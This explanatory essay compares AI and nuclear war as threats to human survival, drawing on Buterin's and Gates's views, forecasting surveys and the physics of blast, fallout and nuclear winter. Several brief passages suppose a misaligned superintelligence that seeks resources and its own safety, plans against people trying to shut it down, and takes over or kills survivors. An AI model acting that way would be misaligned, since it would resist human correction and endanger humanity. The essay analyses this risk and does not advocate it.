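# Why AI Is Ranked Above Nuclear Weapons as a Threat to Human Survival

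## Who ranks nuclear weapons below AI, and what are they ranking?

People who study threats to human survival compare dangers as different as asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. For decades after 1945, nuclear war ranked first in any such comparison. Although AI has never destroyed a city, as nuclear weapons have done twice, many researchers in the field now rank it first.

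The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. In *Counting the Dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020), the historian Alex Wellerstein traced the competing death tolls to two groups of estimates. American studies in the 1940s estimated about 110,000 deaths in the two cities together, while a Japanese-led reassessment in the 1970s estimated about 210,000. Both bombs were small compared with the hydrogen bombs that followed.

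The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates the world's nuclear arsenals every year. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports some 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including retired ones, held by nine states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, including some 4,012 with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the usable warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the yearbook chapter behind these figures, puts the usable stockpile roughly 130 warheads higher than a year earlier. The overall inventory has shrunk since the cold war because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than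 new ones entered service. SIPRI expects that to reverse in the coming years.

Nothing in AI's record compares with this. People who rank AI first are comparing weapons that exist and work with a forecast, mostly about AI systems more capable than any now in use. Whether that comparison is reasonable depends first on what they are counting.

### Which outcome counts

*Extinction* means the death of all humans, though some forecasting studies also count a fall in the population to below 5,000. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if everyone survived. In the forecasting studies that compare these risks, a *global catastrophe* is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people at today's population.

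A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Misaligned AI* pursues aims its makers did not intend. An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain lasting control over the human future against human wishes. Most arguments for ranking AI first involve somebody building a superintelligence that turns out to be misaligned and takes over. A takeover could be an existential catastrophe without killing anybody, while a nuclear war could kill billions and not be one if the survivors eventually recovered.

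Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still rank the two threats in opposite orders, if one ranks them by the chance of mass death and the other by the chance of extinction. The same group can also give both rankings. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate the chances of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate was 10% for nuclear war killing at least a billion people, and 5% for superintelligent AI doing so. For human extinction, the median estimates were 1% for nuclear war and 5% for AI.

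It helps to split the risk in two:

P(extinction) = P(disaster) × P(extinction, given the disaster)

If a disaster means at least a billion deaths, the respondents' median estimates imply that roughly one in ten such nuclear wars would cause human extinction, while an AI disaster on that scale would practically always do so. This is only a rough reading, because the ratio of two medians is not generally the median of the individual ratios. The respondents thought a nuclear disaster was more likely, but they ranked AI higher as an extinction risk because they expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone.

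This was an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the numbers with caution. The poll is poor evidence about the actual risks, but it does show where this group's ranking comes from. A critic who points to Hiroshima, or to the thousands of warheads on missiles, is mostly addressing the factor on which the respondents already put nuclear war ahead.

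### Buterin's exception

Some people who fear AI more than nuclear war do not fear technology in general. They hold what can be called the *AI exception*, the view that AI calls for a caution that most technology does not. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, is one of the clearest examples.

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" calling for faster technological progress driven by markets. Buterin replied in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay of 10,000 words by Fortune (2023)'s count, and much of it agrees with Andreessen. Buterin points to a century of life-expectancy data in which the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh the dips from both world wars, and considers the harm from delaying technology by even a decade "incredibly high". Using smog and the ozone layer as examples, Buterin argues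 that one generation of technology often causes a problem and the next fixes it, but only when people deliberately set out to fix it. Buterin also grants that the pessimists about earlier inventions, from the printing press to the airplane, were wrong on balance.

Buterin makes an exception for AI. He argues that people who call it "just another technology" put it in the wrong class, because it is "a new type of mind" that may overtake human abilities and become the planet's dominant species. The precedents he sees for this are events like humans surpassing monkeys or the origin of life, so the record of pessimists being wrong about airplanes is weak evidence about what AI will do.

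Buterin writes that nuclear war, like an artificial pandemic or the worst climate change, would leave "islands of civilization" to pick up the pieces, however much harm it did. A superintelligence that turned on humanity, he argues, might well leave no survivors: "Even Mars may not be safe." His reason is that a superintelligence would probably seek resources and its own safety, whatever its final goal. Theorists call this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The Earth holds the resources, and humans are a foreseeable threat to the superintelligence's safety. Buterin gives much less support for his claim about nuclear war. He later says that most deaths would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from blast and radiation, which makes survival partly a matter of preparation. That is consistent with islands of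 civilization surviving, but it hardly proves that they would.

Buterin compares how complete each disaster would be if it happened, which is the second factor in the formula above, but not how likely each one is. On the likelihood of an AI disaster, he cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers on average gave a 5–10% chance of AI killing everyone. He calls the whole line of thought "a speculative hypothesis" that has nonetheless survived more than a decade of scrutiny. Someone could accept his points about islands and Mars and still worry more about nuclear war because nuclear missiles are already deployed.

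Two other features of the essay bear on whether Buterin's exception for AI is principled. First, he does not support every other technology. He sorts technologies by whether they favor attack or defense, wants society to speed up the defensive ones, and classes nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral. He is therefore not applying a crude double standard that excuses nuclear weapons and condemns AI. Second, extinction is only part of his concern. He also worries that people could become the pets of well-meaning machines, or live under a regime that AI surveillance keeps in power forever. People would survive these existential catastrophes, so the point about islands of civilization does not apply to them.

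The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind one of the best-known public warnings about AI, read the essay in much the same way. Its *Defensive Accelerationism* summarizes the argument as saying that technology is often great for humanity, "but AI could be an exception to that rule." The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, thought that Buterin had combined "many ideas often thought to be in tension". The nuclear case is a good test of whether the tension is really gone, because nuclear weapons are the nearest thing to a technology that people already treat as an exception.

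### How nuclear war lost first place

The distinction between a terrible war and the end of humanity is older than policymakers' worries about AI. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein drew it in a manifesto, signed by nine others, that Russell released in London in July 1955, a few months after Einstein's death. They wrote that the destruction of great cities would be one of the minor disasters of a war fought with hydrogen bombs, because the world might still recover within a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died. They were more afraid of fallout, since a hydrogen bomb exploded near the ground throws radioactive particles into the upper air, and these drift down over a very wide area. Even at this high point of nuclear fear, they described extinction only as a possibility, writing that the best authorities agreed such a war "might possibly put an end to the human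 race".

Jonathan Schell, a writer at *The New Yorker*, made the fullest case for nuclear extinction in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He relied less on fallout than on damage to the ozone layer and the way separate ecological harms might compound one another. He admitted that nobody could show that a full-scale war would kill everyone, but said that nobody could rule it out either. He argued that we should morally treat a possibility of extinction as we would a certainty, because the whole future is at stake and there would be no second chance.

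That argument applies to any danger, nuclear or not, that might end humanity and that science cannot rule out. People who rank AI first use versions of it today. Schell's successors could hardly object to the form of the reasoning, but they could object that a physical theory of ozone loss, even with its gaps, is easier to check than a theory about the motives of a machine nobody has built.

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* gave the field much of its vocabulary. It defines an existential risk as one that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. By that definition, a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify, but a nuclear war between the United States and Russia might. Bostrom thought the climatic effects were too poorly understood to rule out extinction, and added that a collapse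 of civilization could leave the survivors vulnerable to later threats. The paper also treats nuclear war as a prelude to larger dangers from future technologies.

In it, Bostrom also listed the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) came first and nuclear holocaust second. The possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off came third, and "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth. Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm finding.

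In the Oxford poll six years later, superintelligent AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, well above nuclear war. This doesn't prove that anybody changed their mind, because it compares one philosopher's list with the median answer at a conference. But it does show that in this small community AI had passed nuclear war by 2008, several years before the breakthroughs in neural networks that led to today's systems. A skeptic can take that as a sign that the ranking never rested on evidence about AI. A defender can answer that it was a prediction, made when there was little to gain by it, and that progress since then has made its first step, building a superintelligence, look much less fanciful.

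The philosopher Toby Ord put numbers on the ranking in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from misaligned AI and about one in a thousand from nuclear war. The book reached many readers outside the field and probably did more than any other work to make the ranking familiar.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because "alongside" doesn't rank the risks, someone who thought nuclear war was ten times more dangerous than AI could sign, and so could someone who agreed with Ord that AI is the greater danger. The statement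 is good evidence that prominent AI scientists take extinction seriously as a possible result of their work, but no evidence that they think AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause it.

### Gates in 2026

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also signed that sentence, and has since gone much further. *Bill Gates says the next generation should be 'very afraid'* (Pringle, 2025) reported that he grew up worrying about nuclear war. In July 2023 he did not think AI was a comparable threat. He wrote that its risks were "real but manageable", and *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) described him citing nuclear weapons and cars as things people had feared and then learned to manage.

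Three years later, Gates reversed the comparison. "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing," he told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein in an interview published on 29 September 2026. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the interview at some length. Gates is also a second example of the AI exception. "It's very unnatural for me to think that innovation may be a net negative," he told GeekWire after publishing a long memo on AI that August, adding that it may be one if people fail to manage it properly.

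But Gates was not ranking what Buterin ranked. His immediate fear is of people using AI to make biological weapons. Designing a pathogen worse than smallpox once took the resources of a state, he told Klein, and small groups can now do it with AI's help. He rates that danger as more imminent than AI slipping out of human control. And he does not predict extinction. In the NBC interview excerpts that Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, reported, Gates said that AI could drive events that kill a billion people, "even though it's pretty hard to get to 100%". (Scribner's opening line has Gates foreseeing a future in which AI wipes out humanity, which is more than the quoted words support.)

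In the terms set out above, Gates is talking about a global catastrophe. On that measure "nothing" is hard to defend, since billions also die in some models of a war between Russia and the United States. His stronger argument is about who can do the killing. Nine governments own nuclear weapons, and governments have built up the expertise to handle them over decades. Gates points out that AI came out of private companies and that governments lack the equivalent knowledge. This argument is about restraint and would hold even if no AI system ever had its own aims.

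The case for ranking AI as the greater threat to survival draws on that argument and on two closer to Buterin's. A misaligned superintelligence might plan against the people trying to shut it down, which a warhead can't do because it has no aims. States have used treaties and threats of retaliation to keep nuclear weapons out of war since 1945, and no restraint on AI has a comparable record. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas an AI takeover might leave no survivors, or none in a position to try.

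## How far apart do the estimates put the two risks?

Most surveys ask about AI or about nuclear war but not both, so comparing two surveys usually means comparing different outcomes over different periods. A few sources allow a more direct comparison. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the Oxford conference poll, in which the same people answered the same questions about both risks. Toby Ord estimated both in *The Precipice*. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve people's forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The nuclear results below come from the institute's own account of the tournament, and the AI results come from an account that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

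| Date | Source | Outcome | Horizon | Nuclear | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom, conference participants | At least a billion deaths | Before 2100 | 10% | 5% |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom, conference participants | Extinction | Before 2100 | 1% | 5% |
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2022 | Tournament, superforecasters | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100 | 4% | 2.13% |
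| 2022 | Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| 2022 | Tournament, specialists in each risk | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100 | 8% | 12% |
| 2022 | Tournament, specialists in each risk | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.55% | 3% |

Ord's figures are one person's judgment, and the rest are medians. A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

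Every estimate rates extinction from AI as more likely than extinction from nuclear weapons, but by very different margins. AI extinction is five times as likely in the 2008 poll, about five times among the superforecasters, and between five and six times among the specialists. In Ord's estimate, the best known, it is a hundred times as likely. Hadshar and the institute write that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratio between these two risks, but that seems to be a mistake, since the ratios in their own table differ by a factor of about twenty.

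Almost all of that difference comes from AI. Ord's nuclear figure, 0.1%, is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%, while his AI figure is 26 times theirs. His AI figure is higher partly because he was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes AI takeovers that leave billions of people alive but powerless. The tournament's extinction figure excludes those outcomes.

Ord warned readers that each of his numbers "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Even if the true AI risk were a third of his estimate and the true nuclear risk three times his estimate, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a researcher who writes as MichaelA found a factor of three surprisingly confident for this subject. MichaelA also could not tell what the 10% for "unaligned" AI covers. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control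 for its own ends, but he also mentions people deliberately misusing AI and a gradual shift of power to machines, and he gives no separate estimate for either. If his 10% includes misuse, part of it is a risk from people using a powerful tool, similar in that way to the risk from nuclear weapons.

### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of the experts specialized in one of the risks, and others in existential risk generally or in a different field. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, joined teams and revised their forecasts. The institute paid bonuses for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The medians in the table come from the last stage, after participants had had the chance to persuade one another.

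It is difficult to pay forecasters for accuracy when the outcome will not be known until 2100, and no one would be alive to be paid for correctly predicting extinction. For the long-range questions, the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will say. The hope is that people who are good at this are also good at forecasting events. Some evidence supports this for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it holds over decades.

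Only 13 of the experts who forecast nuclear risk specialized in it, compared with about 30 for AI. The median of 13 forecasts is the seventh-highest, so replacing two or three of the specialists could have changed it noticeably. Their 8% median for nuclear catastrophe has some support, because 45 experts from other fields gave the same median. But those 45 experts' median for nuclear extinction was 0.19%, about a third of the specialists' figure.

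The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The same 88 or so people answered both questions, and they reversed the order of the two risks just as the Oxford participants had fourteen years earlier. The specialists put AI ahead on both outcomes, at 12% to 8% for catastrophe and 3% to 0.55% for extinction. But AI specialists gave the AI estimates and nuclear specialists gave the nuclear ones, so we can't tell how any one group of specialists would have ranked the two risks.

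The order also depends on the date. For the period up to 2030, the superforecasters put nuclear catastrophe at 0.5%, fifty times their 0.01% for AI catastrophe. They also rated nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause extinction by then, at 0.001% against 0.0001%. By 2050 they had AI ahead on extinction, at 0.03% against 0.01%, but they rated nuclear catastrophe more likely at every date. The two groups of specialists gave equal estimates for extinction by 2030, at 0.02% each. In 2022, then, the superforecasters considered nuclear weapons the greater immediate threat on both measures, and AI's lead came from systems that might exist later.

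### From catastrophe to extinction

Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how often it expected a catastrophe to finish humanity off:

- Superforecasters, nuclear: 0.074% ÷ 4% ≈ 2%
- Superforecasters, AI: 0.38% ÷ 2.13% ≈ 18%
- Specialists, nuclear: 0.55% ÷ 8% ≈ 7%
- Specialists, AI: 3% ÷ 12% = 25%

These ratios explain the reversal. The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was less likely than a nuclear one but, if it happened, about nine times as likely to cause human extinction. For the specialists, the difference was less than fourfold.

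The figures are only rough, because the forecaster with the median view on catastrophe may not be the one with the median view on extinction. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.04% and 0.1% respectively. The medians are 4% and 0.1%, which gives a ratio of 2.5%, but none of the forecasters holds that view. Their own ratios are 50%, 1% and 1%, with a median of 1%. With 88 forecasters whose answers range over several orders of magnitude, the error could be larger, and in either direction. A ninefold difference probably would not disappear entirely, but its exact size means little.

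Even as a rough figure, the 18% fits poorly with part of the case for ranking AI first. Buterin argued that a hostile superintelligence might well leave no survivors, and the Oxford medians implied that an AI disaster on the scale of a billion deaths would almost always end in extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply that more than four in five AI catastrophes would leave at least 5,000 people alive. This doesn't necessarily contradict Buterin, because an "AI catastrophe" in the tournament includes disasters well short of a takeover, such as people using AI to make a biological weapon. But some superforecasters did doubt that a hostile AI would bother to kill everyone. Hadshar reports that the skeptical teams argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down.

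Forecasters made nearly the same point about nuclear war: a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would aim at Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. But the more worried participants could name reasons why an AI might go after the remaining people or kill them incidentally. It might try to stop anyone from shutting it down, use up the resources people need to live, or change the environment to suit machines. The main way a nuclear war might kill people whom nobody targeted is nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities might cause.

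The forecasters disagreed sharply about nuclear winter, and the institute thinks this affected their median estimates. Nuclear specialists gave twice the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe but seven times their figure for extinction, which suggests that the two groups disagreed more about the consequences of a war than about its likelihood. Even the superforecasters may have been too pessimistic, since the analyst Vasco Grilo calculated a yearly risk of nuclear extinction more than a million times smaller than theirs.

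### How much weight the small numbers can bear

People are bad at thinking about very small probabilities, and the wording of a question can change their estimates enormously. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public, asking some for percentages and others for odds of the form "1 in X", with examples of very unlikely events to guide them. In the discussion of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader pointed out that the odds version lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because experts mostly arrived with a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still be large.

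Ezra Karger, who led the research, told 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the numbers might be too high or too low (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Some critics go further. The data journalist Shendruk (2026), for example, argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that AI extinction probabilities are not based on any data.

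For a ranking, though, the ratio between the estimates matters more than their level. If the percentage format inflated every answer by the same factor, the estimate for AI would still be five times the one for nuclear weapons. The answers do seem to have had such a common component, since participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. So the ranking may be more reliable than the 0.38% or the 0.074%, unless a bias affected only the AI estimates.

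One such bias could come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed for months of debate about human extinction may not be typical of their profession. Both facts are reasons to discount the experts' AI figures. They cast less doubt on the superforecasters' ranking, which also puts AI ahead of nuclear weapons on extinction risk, by nearly the same ratio.

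The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's forecasts, gave a median of only 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The best-scoring fifth of AI specialists, just five people, gave 0.24%. The superforecasters' figure is close to the whole group's nuclear median of 0.074%, but comparing the two understates the gap between the risks, because people who scored well gave lower estimates for every risk, presumably including nuclear war. Hadshar and the institute also point out that superforecasters are a small social group and may simply know one another's opinions.

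Participants were paid to argue with one another for months, but hardly anyone's views changed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version of the study in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would. It would be less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe when the facts are unlikely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI fit that description in one respect, because their long-range forecasts were unusually extreme but their short-range ones were not. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

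### Nuclear estimates since 2022

The institute returned to nuclear risk with a much larger group of specialists. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a joint study with the Open Nuclear Network, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public said 10%. Alexander Sorg presented an article version of the study at a Harvard seminar in October 2025. Its abstract, published by the Harvard Kennedy School as *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), gives the same medians for experts and superforecasters.

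Ten million deaths is a far lower threshold than a tenth of humanity, so these figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's, but they can be used to check them. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, a superforecaster panel gave only a 1% chance of nuclear weapons killing 10 million people by 2045. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the two medians are consistent only if nearly half of the risk up to 2050 falls in the last five years, which is hard to believe. The experts' answers don't have this problem. Perhaps the sample had changed, or the 2022 forecasts reflected the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A superforecaster median for nuclear war can apparently shift by a factor of about two from one exercise to the next, which is roughly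 the size of the gap between nuclear and AI catastrophe in the tournament.

The experts tied their estimates to events that could happen soon. The median participant thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, which would roughly double the risk. Such estimates are easier to challenge than a bare percentage for 2100, because readers can watch for the events. In a 2005 survey of 79 specialists that Williams and colleagues cite, the median forecast was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but this is weak evidence that the specialists were too pessimistic, because a 20% forecast implies an 80% chance of no attack.

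### AI estimates since 2022

The tournament's forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, which were known by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the specialists 8.6%.

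This undercuts the superforecasters' AI figures more than their nuclear ones. Much of their doubt about AI risk came from doubting that anyone would build sufficiently advanced AI this century. After the tournament, the institute asked them to suppose that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), defined here as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%. If AGI now looks much more likely than it did in 2022, the superforecasters should, by their own reasoning, raise their estimate toward that 1%, which is more than 13 times their median for nuclear extinction.

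The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-range risk. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all the subjects, and as individuals neither beat a simple rule that extended current trends. These results don't show that the most worried people were right, since someone can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether it will kill anybody.

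More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The institute described two scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant, and with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

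The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause, which was 15% by 2100 with rapid progress. The institute divided AI risk by total risk for each respondent and then took the median, which avoids the problem with ratios of medians. AI accounted for 67% of the total with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. With rapid progress, the median expert thought AI more dangerous than all other causes combined, including nuclear war, even when counting deaths rather than extinctions. This goes further than the superforecasters' 2022 ranking. With slow progress, other causes made up most of the risk, and nuclear war could still rank ahead of AI as a cause of catastrophe, as it did in the older ranking. Respondents who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave it a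 smaller share rejected that premise and considered the other dangers substantial in their own right.

The ranking on catastrophe therefore depends partly on how likely rapid progress is. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's earlier announcement of the panel, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030 and the slow one 28%, though a reader who checked the underlying report disputed that description. If those numbers are right, and the futures in between carry a risk somewhere between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly 4–8%. The tournament's medians for nuclear catastrophe were 4% and 8%. This comparison is crude because it mixes averages with medians and combines different surveys, but it suggests that AI and nuclear weapons are now about equally likely to cause mass death.

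Most of the larger estimates in circulation measure something else. In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. This isn't directly comparable to the panel's 1% by 2030, because the bar for catastrophe was much lower. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a million deaths would count, but so would $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

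Even people who have thought hard about AI extinction disagree about the risk far more than people disagree about the risk from nuclear war. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists from opposite ends of the debate. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Ord's figure for nuclear war is 0.1%, so the risk from AI is about the same by the skeptics' estimate and 200 times as high by the worried group's.

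The highest recent median comes from a survey taken in February 2026, before a Summit on Existential Security. The organizers asked attendees for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Few people attend such a summit unless they already think the danger is serious, and some answered after reading memos that other attendees had circulated. The question also covered every cause, so the 25% is not an estimate for AI and can't be compared with a nuclear figure. One respondent, who thought full extinction "fairly hard", put most of the probability on the knock-on effects of new technology, giving the example of a nuclear war after civilization had collapsed.

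## Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

Buterin's idea of "islands of civilization" depends on some people being out of reach of a nuclear war. In 2020 the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish argued on physical grounds that some would be, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*. He estimated that the world had about 14,000 warheads, and that a war in which the major powers fired all of theirs would have a less than 1% chance of causing extinction. He looked at blast, radiation and climate effects, and thought that only the climate effects were even a remotely plausible way for existing weapons to kill everyone.

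### Blast and fire

Ladish deliberately exaggerated the damage. He gave every warhead a yield of one megaton, the energy of a million tons of TNT, although he thought the true average was closer to a tenth of that. He also assumed that everyone would die wherever the blast knocked down most houses. A one-megaton explosion does that over about 155 square kilometers, so the total is:

14,000 × 155 km² ≈ 2.2 million km²

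This is about 250 times the New York metropolitan area. Ladish compared it with 10.2 million km² of urban land and concluded that most cities would be spared. But he got that figure by taking 2% of 510 million km², the surface of the whole planet, including oceans. *Nuclear weapons*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses an estimate of 3.5 million km². By that estimate, Ladish's megaton warheads would flatten more than 60% of urban land.

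His conclusion still holds because the exaggerated yield matters more than the mistake. The area a blast flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a 100-kiloton warhead flattens about 33 km². Fourteen thousand of those would cover some 470,000 km², or 13% of the world's urban land, and nearly half of humanity lives outside urban areas. 80,000 Hours reached the same conclusion with a different calculation, estimating that destroying every urban area would take about 175,000 warheads of 800 kilotons, which together would have nearly nine times the explosive power of all the world's arsenals at their peak. Ladish and the tournament's forecasters also expected a war between great powers to largely spare the Southern Hemisphere.

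### Fallout

The numbers for radiation are more worrying. Ladish estimated that the fallout from a one-megaton ground burst would expose about 8,000 km² to more than 100 rads an hour. A dose of 400 rads kills about half of the people who receive it, so anyone who stayed in the open there would probably die. Multiplying that area by 14,000 warheads gives 112 million km², which is about three quarters of the Earth's land, though Ladish again compared it with the planet's whole surface. He accepted that, in principle, such an attack might reach every place where people live.

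Killing everyone with fallout would be almost impossible in practice. Real warheads are smaller and would produce much less fallout than that would require. Wind spreads fallout unevenly, so some places would get many lethal doses and others nearly none. Military planners also prefer to explode warheads high above cities, which spreads the blast further and drops little fallout nearby. They mostly reserve ground bursts for hardened targets such as missile silos. Fallout also weakens quickly, because the isotopes that radiate most intensely decay fastest. Ladish estimates that even the worst areas would become survivable within weeks, and that people could build an adequate shelter in a day or two with a shovel, boards and earth.

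Newer work suggests that the Southern Hemisphere would not entirely escape the fallout. University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 study that simulated a regional war and tracked radioactive material attached to soot. In the simulation, about 40% of the long-lived material eventually came down south of the equator, spread so thinly that it would mainly be a cancer risk. Weapons tests and the Chernobyl accident also spread fallout around the world, and 80,000 Hours thinks they probably caused thousands of early deaths, far too few to threaten the species.

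The scientists most worried about nuclear war's effects also expect fallout to kill the fewest people. Brian Toon of the University of Colorado has studied nuclear winter since the early 1980s. In the abstract of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (October 2026), he suggests that explosions could kill ten times as many people as fallout, and that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet".

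### How nuclear winter would work

Nuclear winter depends on a chain of events, and if any link fails, the rest do not follow.

The risk of nuclear winter depends first on the choice of targets, because a city contains far more fuel for fires than the open country around a missile silo. American policy is not to threaten civilians on purpose, but many military and industrial targets are in cities. Ladish spoke to officials involved in US nuclear planning and found them well aware of nuclear winter, which gives them a reason to spare cities. War plans are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much this awareness has influenced them.

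Next, the fires in the cities have to become *firestorms*. When enough fuel burns at once in suitable weather, separate fires can merge, and the hot air above them rises so strongly that it pulls in wind from every side. Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki did not.

The fires produce soot, and its effect on the climate depends on how high it rises. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, which is above the weather and begins roughly 12 km up over much of the world. Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot higher. In August 2017, smoke from a forest fire in British Columbia climbed from about 12 km to more than 20 km in a few weeks.

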